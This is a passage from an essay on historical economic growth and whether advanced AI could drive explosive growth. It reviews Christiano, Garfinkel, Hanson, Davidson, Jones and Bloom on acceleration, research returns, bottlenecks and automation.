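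Christiano offered a simpler test. Suppose the economy grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

In Kremer's figures, population grew only about 40-fold over those 10,000 years. If it had grown 13,000-fold, the world would have had fewer than 15,000 people in 10,000 BC. Growth must therefore have been faster after AD 1 than before.

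But Christiano points out that this calculation depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If the true figure was higher and the economy only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same method predicts about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is close enough to 40-fold for errors in the data to explain the difference. In a database that Roodman used to weight his observations, the uncertainty for AD 1 is 75% in either direction. Christiano provisionally accepted that the evidence for acceleration between the start of farming and 1500 might not hold up.

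He still thinks continuous acceleration is the better starting assumption. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth rose over several centuries rather than in one step. Garfinkel replies that a transition could easily take a few hundred years, and that the early part of the rise had a one-off cause that tells us little about a general law of growth. Crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, let farmers in Europe and China use land that had been too poor for other crops.

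They also disagree about what the historical explanations show. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy sources, education, transport and financial institutions. Christiano argues that a long list makes a sudden jump in growth less likely, since there is no obvious reason why so many things should change together. If they changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel thinks some of these changes set off others, though he admits that explanations of how this happened are never fully satisfying.

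Christiano considers a delay of a few centuries in China too small to matter. Random events can easily shift Roodman's model by about 500 years, so an industrial revolution that started in Britain and might have happened independently in China by 2200 would still fit. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory very hard to test against the history of any particular country. A model that allows errors of 500 years is also little use for judging whether growth should have stopped accelerating in 1960.

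### What separate jumps would predict

Even if Garfinkel is right about the past, AI could bring another acceleration. Hanson's paper, which he revised in 2000, treats economic history as a series of periods in which output grew exponentially, each much faster than the last. He prefers a version with three such periods.

| Period | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous period |
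|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 245 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

The date for industry is so late because Hanson's model makes the transition from farming very gradual. On average, the model misses the data by 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the advantage of Hanson's model, which has more adjustable parameters.

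Hanson estimates that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next jump were about as large as earlier ones. His estimates of when this might begin vary widely with the method, and some fall in the past, but he considers a jump within the next century likely if the pattern holds.

There are too few past jumps for this to be more than a guess, and Hanson's model also fits recent growth poorly. It implied that the doubling time would fall from about fifteen years towards six as industry took over, but world output took nineteen years to double after 2000. The slowdown is therefore a problem for more than one theory of acceleration.

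If past growth came in separate jumps rather than along a smooth curve, that wouldn't make a future acceleration implausible. Garfinkel suggests that if growth has jumped twice, one could reasonably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky still thinks the past is a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with continuous acceleration. If better data showed otherwise, he would still consider explosive growth this century plausible, but he would find the case for it somewhat weaker.

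The phase-transition view is also compatible with a forecast of slowing growth. One commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that there may be only a limited number of transformative inventions, most of them discovered in the past 200 years. Growth would then slow as the remaining ones ran out, and the Industrial Revolution would be the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Two or three past transitions are too few to tell whether another will follow.

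Christiano says the historical record leads him only to "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will accelerate. He considers that enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will look like the recent past. To decide whether growth will accelerate, he looks mainly at what is happening in technology.

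## Whether AI would restart accelerating growth

Growth theory can be used to work out how much AI would have to do for growth to accelerate again. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson used it to estimate the chance that explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growing by more than 30% a year, will occur this century. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, instead of every twenty to thirty.

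### Labour as an accumulable input

An input to production is accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms reinvest part of what they earn. For most of history, labour was also accumulable because more food meant more people, and technology was accumulable because more people had more ideas. When all three rise with output, growth speeds up, as in Roodman's four-input model.

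The demographic transition took labour out of this loop. Extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. In Davidson's account, machines and technology alone could not keep growth accelerating, so it settled at a steady rate, with a growing number of researchers offsetting the growing difficulty of discovery. AI that could do any job more cheaply than a person would let extra output increase the supply of labour again, because firms could invest that output in more AI workers.

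*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) dates the break in the loop between people and ideas to about 1880, when birth rates were falling in rich countries, rather than 1960. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate since about 1900. World output kept accelerating until 1960, which Davidson attributes to poorer countries catching up. If he is right, the bend in Alexander's graph marks the end of a rise in catch-up growth, long after the loop had broken in the countries that did most of the inventing.

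Davidson also considers whether harder discoveries, rather than smaller families, ended the acceleration. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even though discoveries became much harder. Growth would have stopped accelerating without that rise in population, even if discoveries had stayed fairly easy. He therefore thinks family size was the crucial factor, but he bases this on models and accepts that the cause is uncertain.

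The Slate Star Codex essay made the same basic argument two years earlier, but there is no clear evidence that it influenced the later reports. Davidson says he builds on Roodman's work, and Roodman names Kremer and Hanson as influences. Neither Roodman's post nor the main text of Davidson's report mentions Alexander. Garfinkel, who had cited the essay in 2020, reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, so Davidson may have known of it.

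### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimates a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that growth then explodes, and multiplies the two. These are lower bounds, and elsewhere in the report he puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30%. He also sees at least a 25% chance of stagnation, with the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100.

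The AI he has in mind would have to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Automation would have to speed up greatly across a very wide range of tasks, since a century of steady progress in it has not raised growth in the leading economies.

Most economists would probably choose a lower number. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey didn't mention AI or show them the long-run acceleration, so they may not have considered the argument.

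### Research alone, or production as well

Suppose AI does all the research but people still do all the other work. With a fixed workforce, output is proportional to technology, A. If a fixed share of output pays for research, then research effort is proportional to A as well, and the yearly addition to technology is

increase in A ∝ A^φ × (research effort)^λ ∝ A^(φ+λ)

Here φ measures how past ideas affect new ones, as in Charles Jones's equation, and λ is the return to research effort. λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the discoveries, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), so growth explodes only if φ + λ is greater than 1.

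*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimated φ at −2.1 from about 80 years of US data, taking λ as 1. That makes φ + λ equal to −1.1, far below the threshold. Each doubling of technology would divide its growth rate by more than four (2^2.1).

Growth could still surge for a while. If technology were growing at 2% a year and AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, growth would jump to 20%. On Bloom's estimate, it would slow from then on, returning to 2% after about 21 years. Technology would by then be at three times its original level, compared with about one and a half times under steady 2% growth.

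The result changes if AI and machines also do the work of production. Output is then proportional to A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run the AI. If a share s of output goes into new machines,

growth rate of K = s × A − rate of wear and tear

Better technology now raises the growth rate of the machine stock, so growth accelerates as long as technology keeps improving, however slowly. In the long run, technology and output speed up together, and the scale exponent B is λ/(2 − φ). With Bloom's estimate, B is 1/4.1, or about 0.24, so each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about 18%. This acceleration is weaker than the one Roodman found in the historical data, but it is still hyperbolic.

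Trammell and Korinek find a similar contrast in their review of the economic literature. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

The essay assumes the research-only case. In Part IV, money buys AI systems that do research, and Alexander doesn't ask who does the rest of the work. He requires computing power for research to rise with the money available, but this only ensures that research effort keeps pace with output, which isn't enough on Bloom's estimate. The historical loop he wants to restore was closer to the second case, because the extra people it produced both farmed and came up with ideas.

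Davidson gives several replies in defense of the case for research-only AI. The one he finds most convincing is that working out how to automate a job is a kind of research, so AI that could do all research would probably automate production too. This seems plausible for office work, but automating physical work also requires building robots, which takes time and materials.

He also replies that φ varies between fields. Bloom and colleagues' figure for computer hardware is 0.8, and Davidson cites an estimate of 0.85 for machine-learning software. With λ at 1, both fields are well above the threshold. AI systems could therefore become cheaper and more numerous at an accelerating rate even if discoveries elsewhere kept getting harder.

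Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that three such loops could sustain accelerating AI progress: about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for making more chips. Faster AI progress would not automatically mean faster growth in the world economy.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of discovery. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output reach infinity within six years.

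This is the best support so far for the essay's version of the argument, because production hardly needs to change at first. But it depends on fast progress in software carrying over to fields where research has been getting steadily less productive. Like Roodman's infinity, the six-year figure comes from equations that leave out limits the real economy would run into.

### Bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, considers 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is possible. Jones's first objection is that this ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points.

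Davidson concedes that this weakens his argument, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth as absurd, but it gives little reason to expect growth that fast.

Jones's main objection is that an economy's growth is limited by what it does badly. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine. Such productivity made food so cheap that farming fell from about half of US output to a couple of percent, and further gains in farming now add little to growth. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up economic growth. Spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive, such as mending a broken leg or travelling across town.

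The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, even unlimited amounts of one task can't replace another. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of 2/3, got a fourfold rise.

In Davidson's formula, if people still do a share m of all tasks and the elasticity is σ, output can rise at most by a factor of

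(1/m)^(σ/(1−σ))

To get Jones's 50% from the same formula, the elasticity would have to be about 0.37. The table compares the two values.

| Tasks done by AI | Rise in output, elasticity 2/3 | Rise in output, elasticity 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 15-fold |

A fourfold rise would allow just over five years of 30% growth, and a 50% rise about eighteen months. Both figures would be higher if people who lost their jobs to AI moved into the remaining tasks. With half of tasks automated, even Davidson's figure allows only a short burst. At 90%, the two economists' figures imply very different futures, and nobody has measured the number they disagree about for an economy like that.

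Growth could also continue if the share of automated tasks kept rising. In Davidson's example, an economy automates half of its remaining tasks in one year, two-thirds of the rest the next year and three-quarters the year after. It never automates everything, but its growth can keep accelerating if machines also keep improving. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

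Automation can't expand the supply of land, minerals and other fixed resources. If their share of income is constant, growth in the fully automated economy accelerates only when that share is below λ/(1 − φ). On Bloom's estimate this is 1/3.1, or about 32%. Kremer thought one third was a generous figure for land even in a world of farmers, so fixed resources would probably not stop the acceleration at once. But if the economy found no substitutes for them, their share would rise as everything else became abundant, and they would become the bottleneck.

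Epoch AI's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considers nine counterarguments, including this one and regulation, and judges most of them unlikely to be decisive. It leaves open, among other questions, how much land and energy would limit growth.

Slow experiments are a harder problem for the essay, because they limit research itself. Jones points out that any set of facts is compatible with many theories, so researchers need new evidence to choose between them. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas would have to wait for someone to build one. Davidson's replies to Jones don't address this directly. He suggests that AI could first raise output through services that need no new infrastructure, such as medical advice, law and teaching. Once people had enough of these, AI could invent something else they valued, such as radical life extension.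 But testing whether a treatment lets people live for a thousand years would itself be a very slow experiment.

Jones also expects political resistance, because doctors and lawyers will try to block systems that replace them and governments are unlikely to dismiss most of their own workers. Davidson suggests that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person approves it, but Jones replies that this person would become the bottleneck. Davidson argues more convincingly that resistance would have to succeed everywhere. If one region automated its economy and grew explosively, others would have to copy it or see it come to dominate world output. Regulation could therefore delay explosive growth for a long time, but it would be less likely to prevent it permanently.

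Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that at least one of the limits on how fast an economy can grow would prevent growth of 30%. He adds that he has spent very little time on the question, which is a significant gap because much of his disagreement with Jones depends on it.

### Whether money now buys research

The essay's loop works only if money can buy research, and AI companies are trying to make that possible. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have openly said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

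The essay's argument suits mathematics best, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. But growth depends on whether ten times the spending would produce close to ten times the discoveries, and on whether those discoveries would raise output. Even a long list of new proofs couldn't establish whether discoveries would raise output.

AI research is a better test, since it requires experiments and could make AI cheaper. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He thought AI might also replace people in coming up with new ideas if progress continued.

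In a comment on the Slate Star Codex essay, a reader called Wolpertinger had made the related point that spending more had worked to some extent in AI projects of the time, such as the language model GPT-2. Each kind of spending brought diminishing returns by itself, but developers made significant progress by combining more machines, longer training and more data. This suggests that money can buy more capable AI, but not that such AI brings a matching increase in discoveries.

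If Clark is right, money can buy much of the engineering in AI research, but he was less sure that it would buy the ideas. As long as people have to supply some of those ideas, AI does what Alexander described to his commenter: it multiplies what researchers can do without removing the limit on their number. Even if AI supplied all the ideas, the experiments would need computing power, which can grow only as fast as the world can build chips and power stations.

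Explosive growth would be far faster than any growth on record. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a tenth of the explosive rate. Davidson acknowledges that even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than 10% a year.

Economists disagree about how much AI would increase growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast forecasts of 30% growth a year with economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to US output over a decade. Davidson thinks explosive growth should show up in parts of the economy well before it reaches the national totals. He cites economist William Nordhaus, who checked US data up to 2014 for seven signs of approaching explosive growth. Five pointed away from it, and the other two suggested it would come around 2100.

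Nordhaus's figures for the information technology sector were slightly more favourable but still showed no sign of an explosion within the next few decades.

Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040 but not against it later in the century, partly because there may be little warning of it in national statistics. He cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's suggestion that a technology's economic effects can lag decades behind what its most advanced versions can do.
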